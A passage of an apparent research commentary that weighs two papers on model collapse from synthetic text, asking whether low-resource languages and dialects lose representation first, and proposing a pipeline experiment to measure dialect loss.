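Jarvis and colleagues start with those subgroups. They define low-resource communities as groups with little text online, and also groups without the money or computing power to collect data and train models. They argue that synthetic text can more easily swamp a small body of human text. Because human text costs much more to produce than synthetic text, poorer communities may end up with a higher proportion of synthetic text in their languages. These communities might have to publish synthetic text to stay represented in training data, at the risk of degrading their own language's data.

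They also object that the calculation that complete collapse by chance would take trillions of models assumes an enormous amount of text. The objection is fair, but even for a community with a million tokens instead of a quadrillion, collapse would take about a billionth as many models, which is still thousands. For a dialect as a whole, biased selection and rewriting are more urgent threats than chance.

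Their own experiment is weak evidence. They measured how well GPT-2 predicted sentences in several languages. When they added generated sentences, the distributions shifted and overlapped, with Swedish and Polish changing most. They call the result preliminary, and the figure's caption and the main text are inconsistent about whether they added 5,000 or 2,000 samples. GPT-2 was also trained mostly on English, so it is a poor proxy for how a multilingual system would handle these languages.

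The web data does not yet support the prediction that smaller languages will have a higher proportion of synthetic text. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 33% of English-only pages but only 17% of pages without English. However, the second group mixes major languages such as German with much smaller ones, and the detector found only 36% of the AI text in a non-English benchmark. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages for which the researchers had no test data. A small language could therefore have far more AI text than average without anyone noticing.

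The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Jarvis and colleagues agree with Schaeffer and colleagues about the loss of rare content; their own claim is about who loses first and most. They also concede that with enough human data, a community's text might settle at a level no more biased than the first model's output. An experiment that found this for a low-resource language or dialect would be strong evidence against their position.

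Schaeffer and colleagues weigh studies by how closely they match real training, and they ask researchers to state which kind of collapse they mean and how fast it happens. By that standard, a study could persuade them that dialects are in danger if its training loop accumulated data and used a filter that developers actually use, but not if the loop only replaced data.

Researchers could test part of the question without training a model. They could run several thousand human-written dialect documents and matched standard ones through an open pipeline such as Nemotron-CC's, then count the dialect features in the output. This would measure both the filters' r and the loss from rewriting on the same documents. Both groups would have reason to accept the result, since the pipeline is realistic and the text comes from a community that Jarvis and colleagues are concerned about.
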